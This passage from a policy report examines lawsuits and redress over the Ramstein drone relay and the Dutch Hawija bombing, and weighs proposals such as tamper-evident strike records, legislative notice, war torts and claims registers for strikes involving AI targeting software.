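The family could not sue the United States in Germany, because states are generally immune from each other's courts for military acts. They sued Germany instead, for allowing the United States to use Ramstein, an American air base in the south-west of the country. The base's known role is to relay signals between drones over Yemen and their distant crews, although some reports say the crews fly the drones from the base itself.

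The family wanted Germany to stop the use of Ramstein altogether. They argued that because the German constitution protects the right to life, Germany had to act against unlawful killings that depended on its territory. An administrative court in Cologne rejected the claim, accepting the government's view that the American strikes supported Yemen's own fight against al-Qaeda, with Yemen's agreement. On 19 March 2019 a higher court in Münster partly reversed that decision. It ordered Germany to take suitable steps to ensure that the United States used the base for strikes in Yemen only in line with international law, according to *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021), published by GPIL, a chronicle of German practice in international law.

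The government appealed, and in November 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned the Münster order. The court held that passing data through Ramstein was too weak a link to Germany to create a duty towards people in Yemen. Two of the relatives then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025, a decade after the litigation began.

*Germany* owes a general duty, the Constitutional Court held, to uphold basic human rights and the core rules of the law of war, even where events take place abroad. *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* (2026), a case note in a German law journal, reproduces the court's summary of this principle. The general duty becomes a specific duty to protect particular people only if two conditions hold:

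- There is a sufficient connection to the authority of the German state.
- There is a serious risk that the other state will systematically violate the applicable international law.

The claim failed on the second condition because the lower courts' findings did not show a serious risk of systematic violations. The judges therefore did not decide whether the relay at Ramstein was a sufficient connection, according to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*.

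The word "systematically" makes the test very hard for a bereaved family to meet. Even if the relatives had proved that the Khashamir strike was illegal, they would still have had to show that such violations were part of how the programme worked. That would have required the selection rules and the files on many other strikes, which the United States held. The German government could have asked for them, but the court did not require it to.

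The European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights, which supported the claimants, said in *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025) that the court had failed to send a strong signal. DW stressed in *US drone war* (2025) that the court had not absolved Berlin of all responsibility. Both are fair descriptions of the ruling, because the relatives lost, but people with better evidence of a pattern could use the same test against Germany, even if they had never been there.

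### Hawija: a real bomb factory and a missed danger

Around midnight on 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s bombed a factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq, where ISIS made car bombs. The explosives inside went off, and the blast reached far beyond the factory. The US military's investigation, *CIVCAS at Al Hawijah ISIL VBIED Factory* (2015), counted 136 buildings destroyed and 127 severely damaged. The official Dutch commission put the civilian death toll at 70 or more, and the Dutch peace organisation PAX says at least 85 people died.

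At Hawija, unlike at the school in Minab, the planners identified the target correctly but misjudged the quantity of explosives there. In its reply to the Sorgdrager commission, *Kabinetsreactie rapport commissie Sorgdrager* (2025), the Dutch cabinet acknowledged that the coalition and the Netherlands had both known of explosives on the site and of the risk of a second explosion. Yet The Intercept (2022) found from released documents that the American damage estimate had flagged only a shed. The chief of targets wrote afterwards that the effects of such explosions were "impossible to estimate with any level of accuracy". If so, that was a reason for extra caution near homes. The weapons store at al-Qaim, which the United States bombed in 2024, raises much the same problem.

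The Dutch could do little to check the American work. They had no intelligence of their own on the site, and no Dutch military lawyer was there to advise the officer who could veto strikes, according to Just Security's *The Netherlands Apologizes for Involvement in Hawija Airstrike* (2025). The Dutch officers did have the attack moved from 9 pm to just before midnight, when fewer people would be in the street. The commission praised this precaution, but the later hour could not help people at home near the factory, who were if anything more likely to be there at midnight.

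### Years of silence

The morning after the strike, the Dutch detachment's commander ticked "no" on a form that asked whether he suspected civilian harm, because he had seen no "hard evidence". On 9 June officials showed the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, a compilation of video from the attack and its aftermath. The commission later concluded that it must have been clear to everyone present that civilians had almost certainly died. Hennis-Plasschaert did not tell parliament. The American investigation, completed that September, found that civilian casualties were "probable" and that the strike was lawful.

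Hawija's residents did not know whose aircraft had bombed them until journalists proved Dutch involvement in 2019. Parliament then pushed for an independent inquiry. The commission, chaired by Winnie Sorgdrager, began work in 2020 and reported in January 2025. It found that:

- the intelligence services had missed a large quantity of explosives;
- the Netherlands had relied entirely on American intelligence and had too few suitable staff at the coalition's air headquarters to judge it;
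- the commander who approved the strike had knowingly taken a risk, because he thought it vital to destroy the car bombs;
- ministers had repeatedly given parliament incomplete and incorrect information;
- the compensation had come too late and was too small.

One of the incorrect statements was that the pilot could have called off the mission. DutchNews' *Defence minister misinformed parliament on bombing of Hawija* (2025) reported that the pilot had no say. The commission left it to the courts to decide whether the strike was lawful.

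The cabinet apologised in March 2025. Less than two weeks later, the newspaper de Volkskrant reported on missing video of the destruction that a Dutch F-16 had shot the morning after the bombing. The ministry had told the commission that the footage had been overwritten, but staff found it within days. A second inquiry concluded that the originals had been in the archives of two air bases throughout. It blamed misunderstandings, staff changes and poor organisation, and found no sign that anyone had deliberately hidden them. A military can therefore sincerely deny having a record that is in its own archive, which could also plausibly explain CENTCOM's statement that it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped to pick the target at al-Qaim.

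In January 2026 the defence minister at the time, Ruben Brekelmans, apologised in person in Hawija. He met about 100 residents, according to the Dutch Ministry of Defence's letter to parliament, *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026). Shafaq News' *Netherlands admits "error" in deadly 2015 Hawija airstrike* quotes an apology for "an error based on inaccurate intelligence". The government still maintains that the strike was lawful, which is compatible with the apology because a mistake does not by itself make an attack unlawful.

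### Projects instead of payments

From 2020 the Netherlands paid two international agencies €4,424,855 to clear rubble and repair farming and industrial infrastructure in Hawija. Survivors had asked for an apology and individual compensation. The government has since promised about €10 million more for projects. In total that comes to

€14.4 million / 70 ≈ €206,000

for each death that the commission counted. People who were injured or lost their homes would also have claims, so this is not what each family would have received. But it suggests that money is not the obstacle, and an internal memo to the minister from the Dutch Ministry of Defence, dated 13 July 2026, lists financial considerations as "not applicable".

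The main reason for refusing individual payments is legal. The Dutch Ministry of Defence told parliament in May 2026 that the Netherlands is responsible but not liable for a lawful act of war. It argued that paying anyway would lead victims of future lawful strikes to expect the same. It also said that, ten years later, it was almost impossible to establish who had suffered what or to exclude former ISIS sympathisers.

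The worry about precedent is legitimate, though an ex gratia payment would not concede liability. The practical objections are weaker. The government caused much of the delay, and a Dutch television programme reported in April 2026 that the ministry could identify individual victims from existing files. The ministry knew of a compensation office in Kirkuk, the provincial capital, but had not looked at any personal files, because it had already decided not to pay.

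Parliament disagreed, and on 30 June 2026 it passed a motion asking the government to explore limited payments in well-documented cases. Two parties in the governing coalition had said they were open to the idea. Two weeks later the minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz, declined to carry out the motion. Her ministry argued that paying only people with good documents would be unfair to those without them. That is true, but under the present policy neither group receives anything. Members of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, have since challenged the refusal. In 2024 the ministry also promised to look into medical help for children hurt in the bombing, but this seems to have stalled, and PAX's *Ten years after Hawija* reports no progress since.

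### The lawsuit in The Hague

By February 2022, 11 Iraqi civilians were suing the Dutch state over injuries to themselves and their families. At a hearing in October 2023, many of the claimants told the judges about that night, and some brought photographs of their dead relatives. Their lawyers argued that the Dutch could have foreseen a large second explosion at a bomb factory, and that many displaced people were living nearby.

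The state replied that the coalition had studied the pattern of civilian life around the site and expected damage to one neighbouring building at most. It said it could not produce the target file because most of it was classified and belonged to the United States. The court was not satisfied, because a state that claims to have acted lawfully has to support that claim, as PAX's *Court orders the Netherlands to provide more evidence in Hawija case* explains. The court assigned a separate group of judges to decide whether the state's reasons for withholding documents were valid. The case was still pending in July 2026, and no judgment seems to have followed by early December.

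An earlier Dutch case suggests what the judges might do if the documents never arrive. In 2007 Dutch forces bombed a walled compound near Chora, in Afghanistan, at 4.30 in the morning, while families slept there. The Hague District Court (2022) rejected the state's argument that the claim had come too late. The state said the Taliban had been firing from the compound, but the last known activity was more than 12 hours earlier. According to Courthouse News Service, the court found too little information for "a reasonable commander" to regard the compound as a military target. The Netherlands later paid individual compensation.

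In the Chora case, the court held the gaps in the state's evidence against the state. The Hawija judges could do the same with the missing American file. But they could also accept that the secrecy is justified and decide without the file, and PAX warns that the verdict might then rest on an incomplete picture. Hawija is a harder case for the claimants because nobody disputes that the factory was a military target. They have to show that the planners should have expected the size of the explosion.

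The Dutch government has been more willing to compensate victims when the target itself was wrong. In March 2016 Dutch aircraft killed seven civilians when they bombed a university residence in Mosul that American intelligence had wrongly identified as an ISIS site. Ten years later the ministry apologised to the relatives and offered compensation, according to *Investigation, apologies and compensation for the bombing of university staff in Mosul*, a statement by their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira. Yeşilgöz, the minister who acknowledged the Mosul deaths, refused individual payments for Hawija that summer.

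### What the claimants needed and what they got

| | Suit against the United States | Suit against Germany | Hawija suit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What they had to prove | That the strike was unlawful, once a court agreed to consider it | A sufficient link to the German state and a serious risk of systematic violations | That the attack was unlawful given what the planners knew or should have known |
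| Who held the proof | The United States | Mostly the United States | The United States held the target file; the Netherlands had flight video and its own reports |
| What it cost them | More than two years in court | About a decade in court | At least four years so far, and testimony in The Hague |
| What they gained | No ruling on the facts; one judge's criticism of the system | No remedy; a test that others can use | An order that the state support its defence; no damages yet |

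The people of Hawija obtained most of their redress outside the courts. Journalists identified the Dutch air force as responsible, and members of parliament then forced the inquiry that led to the apology and more project money. The Netherlands also opened a reporting point for civilian harm and promised to include a lawyer and an intelligence specialist in the teams that approve its strikes on relevant missions. The bin Ali Jaber family had no comparable help from the US Congress, but they were offered money through Yemeni officials, which is more than families in Somalia are known to have received.

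### What an AI contribution would change

Using AI software in a strike would not change which state is responsible. The Netherlands is responsible for the Hawija bombing, even though the intelligence was American, because Dutch aircraft dropped the bombs.

Arguing that a program misidentified the victims would not get a claim past the American courts, because it amounts to arguing that the strike was a mistake, a question *El-Shifa* bars courts from deciding. Suing the software company might not help either. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, lets judges hear claims that military contractors broke the law, as in the abuse of detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq. But it shields lawful conduct that the military controlled, and supplying targeting software would probably qualify. The D.C. Circuit rejected this approach because judges would have to decide whether the conduct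 was lawful before knowing whether they could hear the case.

In Germany, AI might help a claimant. A program applies the same rule to everyone it assesses, so an unlawful rule could produce the same violation in many strikes. Proof of such a rule would be stronger evidence of systematic violations than the facts of any single attack. The 2012 allegation involves an early version of this problem, since signature strikes select people by where they live, whom they associate with and how they behave. Nobody has reported whether software or analysts matched those patterns at Khashamir.

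The largest effect would be on proving negligence. Under the standard that the Hague court applied to Chora, judges would ask whether a reasonable commander would have relied on the program's output. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 buildings in a town are military, and that a program detects 90 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the civilian buildings. The number of correct flags is

0.9 × 20 = 18

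and the number of false ones is

0.05 × 980 = 49

Only 18 of the 67 flagged buildings, or 27 per cent, are military. A commander who knew this would be hard to defend for bombing based on a flag alone, but would have a much better case after confirming each flag with fresh surveillance. The claimants would therefore need to know the program's error rates in similar terrain, what the military knew about those rates, and what else the analysts checked before the strike.

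Intent would remain harder to prove, because an officer could easily blame the software and call the strike an honest mistake. The best evidence of knowledge would be records like those insiders described in Gaza and Minab, such as an accepted estimate of civilian deaths or a bypassed warning.

Even the state being sued might lack this evidence, because a country that bombed on the recommendation of an ally's software may never have received the software's error rates or logs.

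## Proposals for records, independent inquiry and claims

Some reform proposals would require militaries to keep the evidence that claimants lack and let outsiders examine it. Others would let victims receive compensation without proving a crime.

### A record for every strike

The simplest proposal would require a military to keep a record of every strike showing which software it used, what the software displayed and who approved the attack. Investigators would have a right to see these records.

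Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, include a version of this in a scoring system for cyber weapons that choose their own targets. One of its five parts measures whether a log of each action survives and whether a body outside the deploying unit can review it. That part carries only a tenth of the weight. A weapon with full marks on the other four parts and no log at all would score

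0.25 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.90

The pass mark is 0.875 if the target most likely to be civilian has an 85 per cent chance of being civilian. Nayak and colleagues say assessors must also check each part separately, but their draft treaty clause mentions only the total. A separate duty to keep records would be safer, because good marks elsewhere could not offset a failure to keep them.

Militaries would have to keep the records for a long time. AFRICOM accepted the third death at El Buur seven years after the strike, and the German case over Khashamir ended almost 13 years after the missiles hit.

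Investigators would also need to know that nobody had altered a record in the meantime. In 2013 Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, suggested a way to check this for autonomous weapons without publishing anything secret. The military puts each record through a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters, and deposits the string with an outside body:

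fingerprint = H(record + random number)

Changing a single character of the record would produce a different fingerprint. The random number stops an enemy from guessing likely records and testing them against the deposited string. If an inquiry later obtains the record, it can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the deposited string.

The fingerprint cannot show that a record was true when it was written, or that the military made one for every strike. Numbering the records in sequence would expose gaps, and inspectors could compare the total with the number of bombs and missiles that left the stockpile. A missing record should also count against the military, as gaps in the state's evidence did in the Dutch case over Chora, so that commanders do not benefit from losing incriminating files.

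The main practical objection to keeping these records is the burden on staff during a fast campaign. Software can do most of the recording, as it already does for the NGA's "machine-generated" labels. Automatic recording also addresses the concern that officers who expect an inquiry will write their entries to look good in it. For example, if an officer claimed to have reviewed a file carefully but had it open for only 20 seconds, the system would have recorded the time.

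Strikes by autonomous weapons are harder to record because nobody in a command centre sees the final choice of target. The weapon has to store the log or transmit it by radio before impact. An airliner's flight recorder is built to survive a crash but weighs around 4.5 kg, while a whole Kargu-2 drone weighs about 7 kg. A bare memory chip weighs almost nothing but may not survive the explosion.

An enemy could also recover the log. To keep the contents secret, the weapon could encrypt each entry with a key that cannot decrypt it, while the military keeps the decryption key at home. Somali or Yemeni investigators who found the chip would then need the military's help to read it. A treaty could require two keys to decrypt the log, with an outside body holding one of them, so that the military could not read and secretly rewrite it alone. Victims would still depend on the military to use its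 own key.

### Notice to legislatures

Malik and colleagues published a framework in October 2026 that would require governments to notify a security-cleared committee of their own legislature within 72 hours of authorising the deployment of an autonomous cyber weapon. The government would confirm that it had identified the responsible unit and commander and that someone had assessed proportionality. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable harm to others, without handing over the underlying intelligence.

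The committee could then question the reviewers in closed session and publish a redacted finding. Officials could easily invent a written assurance, but several of them would struggle to keep a false story consistent under follow-up questions.

One objection is that legislators have little reason to do this work. Political scientists have long argued that legislators would rather wait for complaints than look for problems. Malik and colleagues reply that a dated notice turns an open-ended duty to search into a limited duty to respond, but they say they know of no direct test of this. The problem is probably worse for strikes abroad, because the victims' families have no vote in the country that carried out the strike.

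Another objection is that a government could avoid the duty by never completing the internal review that triggers it. Malik and colleagues accept this and would attach the duty to the authorisation itself.

The law is another obstacle. Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one, the US congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and only if it concerned an operation under intelligence rather than military authority. The British committee can examine a particular operation only if it and the prime minister agree that the operation is over. Australia's cannot review particular operations at all. In these countries, legislators gained access to secrets partly in exchange for a promise to stay out of current operations.

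Canada offers a better model. A minister there can block review of an ongoing operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons, and the block ends when the operation does. Malik and colleagues propose adding a duty to notify at the start.

Their framework covers only systems that act without human approval of each engagement, so it would not apply to Maven or the Gospel. Extending it to decision-support software might be easiest in the United States, where the defence secretary must already notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of certain lethal or capture operations against specific people. Congress could require these notices to include the software used. Attacks on an armed group's positions may fall outside that law, so Congress would also have to widen the range of operations it covers.

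AFRICOM carried out 124 strikes in 2025, so a notice for each would mean about one every three days. Separate notices would be impossible on a day like the first of the Iran war, when the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. One notice could cover the whole operation, but then the school in Minab would have been one mislabelled entry on a very long list.

### Secrecy and closed review

Militaries have good reasons to keep parts of a target file secret, sometimes even after the operation ends. A file can expose an informant or reveal how sharp a drone's camera is. Error rates are sensitive too, because an enemy that knows a detector fails in snow or on targets under netting can exploit the weakness.

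Withholding other facts is much harder to justify. After a strike, people on the ground know where the bombs fell. Confirming that an American missile hit a particular house, or that software had flagged it, gives away little unless it also reveals how the military detected something. Militaries could therefore disclose the conclusion without the evidence, and let reviewers with security clearance check that the evidence supports it.

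Reviewers would not need to read everything. Suppose that 5 per cent of the files from a large campaign lack a proper check of the target. If reviewers draw 50 files at random, the chance that they find at least one bad file is

1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92

A random sample can therefore reveal a pattern, which would also help claimants in Germany, where the test is a serious risk of systematic violations. It is much less useful to one family, because in a campaign of 1,000 strikes the chance of drawing theirs would be only 5 per cent. Reviewers would therefore also need the right to open any file that a complaint concerns.

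The most serious weakness of closed review is that reviewers hear only the military's side. If a file describes a dead man as a fighter, his brother cannot dispute the claim because he never sees it. In some secret hearings, British courts use special advocates, who are security-cleared lawyers representing the excluded person. But once these lawyers have seen the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss the case freely with that person. Strike reviewers could reduce the problem by interviewing relatives before opening the file, and again afterwards with questions that do not reveal its contents.

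Closed review also needs a deadline for publishing its findings. The Minab findings stayed private for months after the investigators finished, and a secret process with no time limit would make such delays easier. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, argue that countries can agree on standards for testing military AI without disclosing sensitive details. Each government would run the tests with its own staff. This protects secrets well, but victims would again have to rely on the attacker's account of the result.

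### Payment without proof of a crime

Rebecca Crootof first proposed "war torts" in a 2016 law review article about autonomous weapons. A tort is a civil wrong, usually remedied with money instead of punishment. An autonomous weapon might, without anyone intending it, do something that would be a war crime if a person did it deliberately. Crootof argued that the state should be liable for such serious violations of the law of war, whether or not anyone was guilty of a crime. In 2022 she extended the idea to all weapons and to lawful attacks, so that a state would pay for civilian harm even if it had broken no rule.

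Her narrower version would miss most of the strikes in which militaries have used AI, because people approved them. It could also reward militaries for adding a nominal human check to a weapon, since an officer could take a strike outside the scheme by clicking "accept". The wider version avoids both problems because it applies however the attacker chose the target.

Nayak and colleagues have drafted treaty wording along the narrower lines, for cyber weapons. It makes a state responsible for harm from a weapon's autonomous action "within the parameters of its deployment authorisation", whether or not a person was involved in choosing the target. The state is not responsible if it shows that the weapon had passed the control score and that the harm came from an action outside its programmed limits. Victims could therefore get nothing when a well-tested weapon malfunctions, even though nobody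 is likely to be guilty in such cases.

States mainly object to the wider version because they would be paying for lawful acts. The Dutch government gave that reason for refusing individual payments in Hawija. Crootof answers that lawful acts still cause harm, and that the law currently leaves victims to bear the whole loss. Such a scheme would also give militaries a financial reason to prefer careful methods.

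States might instead come to treat payments as the price of killing civilians, since the sums would be small beside a military budget. If the United States paid $100,000 for each of the 153 deaths it has admitted in Yemen, the total would be $15.3 million, about what Congress set aside for ex gratia payments from 2020 to 2024. Deterrence would have to come mostly from prosecutions, which war torts would still allow, and from the publicity around each finding.

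War torts remove the need to prove fault, but they would not help a family whose attacker denies the strike, because someone still has to establish whose weapon it was and that the dead were civilians.

### A forensic service for states that lack one

A standing service could collect and analyse evidence of strikes for states without laboratories. It would train local people to photograph fragments, buy satellite images soon after a reported strike, and keep weapons specialists and a laboratory on call. Phone apps such as eyeWitness to Atrocities, which the International Bar Association launched in 2015, already record the time and place of a photograph and keep an unaltered original. A nurse in a strike area could use one if she had internet access.

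The UN has parts of such a service. Its satellite centre, UNOSAT, analyses images for governments and relief agencies. In 2016 the General Assembly set up a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria, over the Syrian government's objections. No permanent member has a veto in the Assembly, so the United States could not on its own block a similar body, although it could refuse to pay for it.

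The main difficulty is government consent. A separate UN team gathered evidence of ISIS crimes in Iraq at the Iraqi government's request, and it closed in 2024 because Iraq did not want it to continue. A service that only governments could call on would be of little use after a strike the government had requested. An African Union service would know the region better, but its member states might be even less willing to embarrass another member.

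The service could instead accept requests from families, hospitals and rights groups. It would not need permission to buy satellite images, or to examine photographs and interview witnesses outside the country. Collecting fragments in al-Shabaab's territory would still be dangerous no matter who authorised it, and the attacker could still dispute where a fragment came from. The service could help establish who carried out a strike, but it could seldom show what part AI had played.

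### How Ukraine's claims system works

The Register of Damage for Ukraine is the most developed attempt to record claims during a war. The UN General Assembly recommended a register in November 2022, by 94 votes to 14 with 73 abstentions. The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, set it up in 2023. The register is based in The Hague and began taking claims in April 2024.

Claimants file through Diia, the Ukrainian government's app and website, which already holds much of their identity data. They describe the harm, give its date and place, and attach evidence such as photographs or official documents. The first category was for damaged and destroyed homes, and later ones include the death of a close relative. Staff check that a claim concerns harm caused in Ukraine since 24 February 2022 by Russia's unlawful acts, and the Register's board decides whether to record it. The Register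 does not decide how much claimants are owed or pay them.

In December 2025, more than 30 states and the European Union signed a convention to create a commission that would decide claims. People had already filed more than 80,000 claims. At that point the commission still needed 25 ratifications and enough money to start work. Ratifications since then may have brought it closer to starting, but paying awards would also require a compensation fund.

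The obvious source of compensation is Russian state money. About €210 billion of it remained frozen in the EU in late 2025, though European leaders declined that December to use it to back a loan to Ukraine. There is a precedent for making the attacker pay. After Iraq invaded Kuwait, a UN commission awarded $52.4 billion and paid it from a share of Iraq's oil revenue, which the Security Council controlled.

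Somalia and Yemen lack the money and the votes for a claims process like Ukraine's. No fund of seized American assets exists, and the United States can veto any Security Council resolution to create one. Ukraine's government also helps its citizens file claims, while Somalia's government depends on the force its citizens would be claiming against. Yemen has two rival authorities, and each would dispute the other's documents.

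The UN General Assembly treated Russia's whole invasion as unlawful, so a Ukrainian family does not have to prove that the missile that hit its home broke the law of war. But American strikes in Somalia have the Somali government's consent, so a Somali family would have to show that the strike that harmed it was unlawful, unless the claims body adopted something like war torts.

A register without a commission would be much easier to copy. It would need a host, secure storage and a few staff who speak Somali or Arabic, but not the attacker's agreement. Families could file evidence while witnesses are still alive and medical records still exist. Staff would have to tell them from the start that they might never be paid, and protect their names from al-Shabaab or the Houthis.

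### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties decide by consensus. On 21 November 2026 a review conference in Geneva agreed to develop new rules on autonomous weapons within two years. It left open whether the rules would be legally binding. Farge (2026) reported in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* that around 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them.

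*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that at about two in the morning the draft still referred to negotiating an instrument with prohibitions and restrictions. Russia objected, and by half past three "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions had been removed. Any single party can still block the result. The conference chair called the agreement a significant achievement after more than ten years of talks, but states have agreed only to keep talking, with a deadline.

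The talks do not cover AI decision-support systems as militaries normally use them. In September the convention's expert group adopted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Maven does not fit this description when an officer approves a target it has suggested and a crew drops the bomb.

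The boundary is less clear for networks of sensors, software and weapons. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the adopted text requires only that they operate together. A program that analyses images might then count as part of a weapon if its output could feed one that attacks by itself. Sari thinks such a program might need the legal review that Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires for new weapons. But the United States has not joined the protocol, and a review before the software enters service would not help a family find out how it was used in a particular strike.

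Some earlier drafts included more provisions useful to investigators. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's December working draft, required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that might have broken the law of war. The word "internal" would let a military keep investigating itself, as at El Buur. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said that a July 2026 draft required traceability and explainability, and urged states to keep that clause. The November decision does not oblige states to include it.

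The Red Cross also wanted to restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus that carries soldiers can be back in civilian use by the time of the attack. The school in Minab shows that buildings carry the same risk, although people approved that target.

Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the September report a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty, though weaker than the discussions behind it. Supporters could now negotiate outside the UN talks, as states did for the treaties banning landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States and Russia joined neither treaty. A new treaty without them could still bind their allies, and might require a country like the Netherlands to obtain an ally's software records before bombing on its advice.

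Such a treaty would need a wider definition to cover decision support. Simmons-Edler and colleagues offer one that includes machine learning used to advise on lethal force, even under human oversight, and list Maven and Lavender as examples. Their proposed standards concern testing, so negotiators would have to add a duty to keep records of individual strikes.

### Testing the proposals on Jamaame and al-Qaim

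At Jamaame, the main dispute is whether American weapons killed the civilians, and no AI role is known. At al-Qaim, the United States has accepted one death but has not said whether software flagged the site. The table shows which of the three steps from a death to a remedy each proposal would probably have changed.

| Proposal | Jamaame, 2025 | Al-Qaim, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strike record that outsiders can review | Attribution | Redress: an explanation |
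| Notice to Congress, as drafted | None | None |
| War torts for autonomous weapons only | None | None |
| War torts for all civilian harm | Redress, if attribution succeeds | Redress: payment |
| Forensic service | Detection and attribution | Redress: an explanation |
| Register without a commission | None directly; preserves evidence | None directly; preserves evidence |
| Claims commission with money | Redress, if attribution succeeds | Redress: payment |
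| UN rules, with the September definition | None | None |

A strike record that only AFRICOM could read would have changed little at Jamaame, because the command presumably knows where its weapons landed. An outside reviewer could have compared the aim points with the destroyed homes and published the result in one sentence. At al-Qaim, the record would have helped even in an internal inquiry, if the rules had required CENTCOM's investigators to check it. They could then have told the family what part, if any, Maven had played.

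As drafted, the 72-hour notice would not have applied to either strike. With a wider trigger, Congress might have learned about the use of Maven in the al-Qaim operation a few weeks before the public did. More usefully, it would have given legislators the names of people to question after the student's death.

A forensic service could have begun investigating Jamaame without entering the town. Its staff could have examined the wounded boy in Mogadishu, compared the lists of the dead and bought satellite images of the craters. This evidence might have shown whether bombs or mortars hit each house, but not whose aircraft dropped any bombs. In al-Qaim, the service could have examined any fragments from the wrecked car.

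Payment to Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi's family under a war torts scheme would also depend on which weapon killed him. If it was a militia rocket from the bombed store, the scheme would need a rule that an attacker pays for explosions its bombs set off. Without that rule, the United States could accept the scheme and still argue that a militia's weapon killed him. With the rule, his family would have a strong claim, since the American condolence letter already names him. The Jamaame families could file the same claim, but they would first have to overcome AFRICOM's finding.
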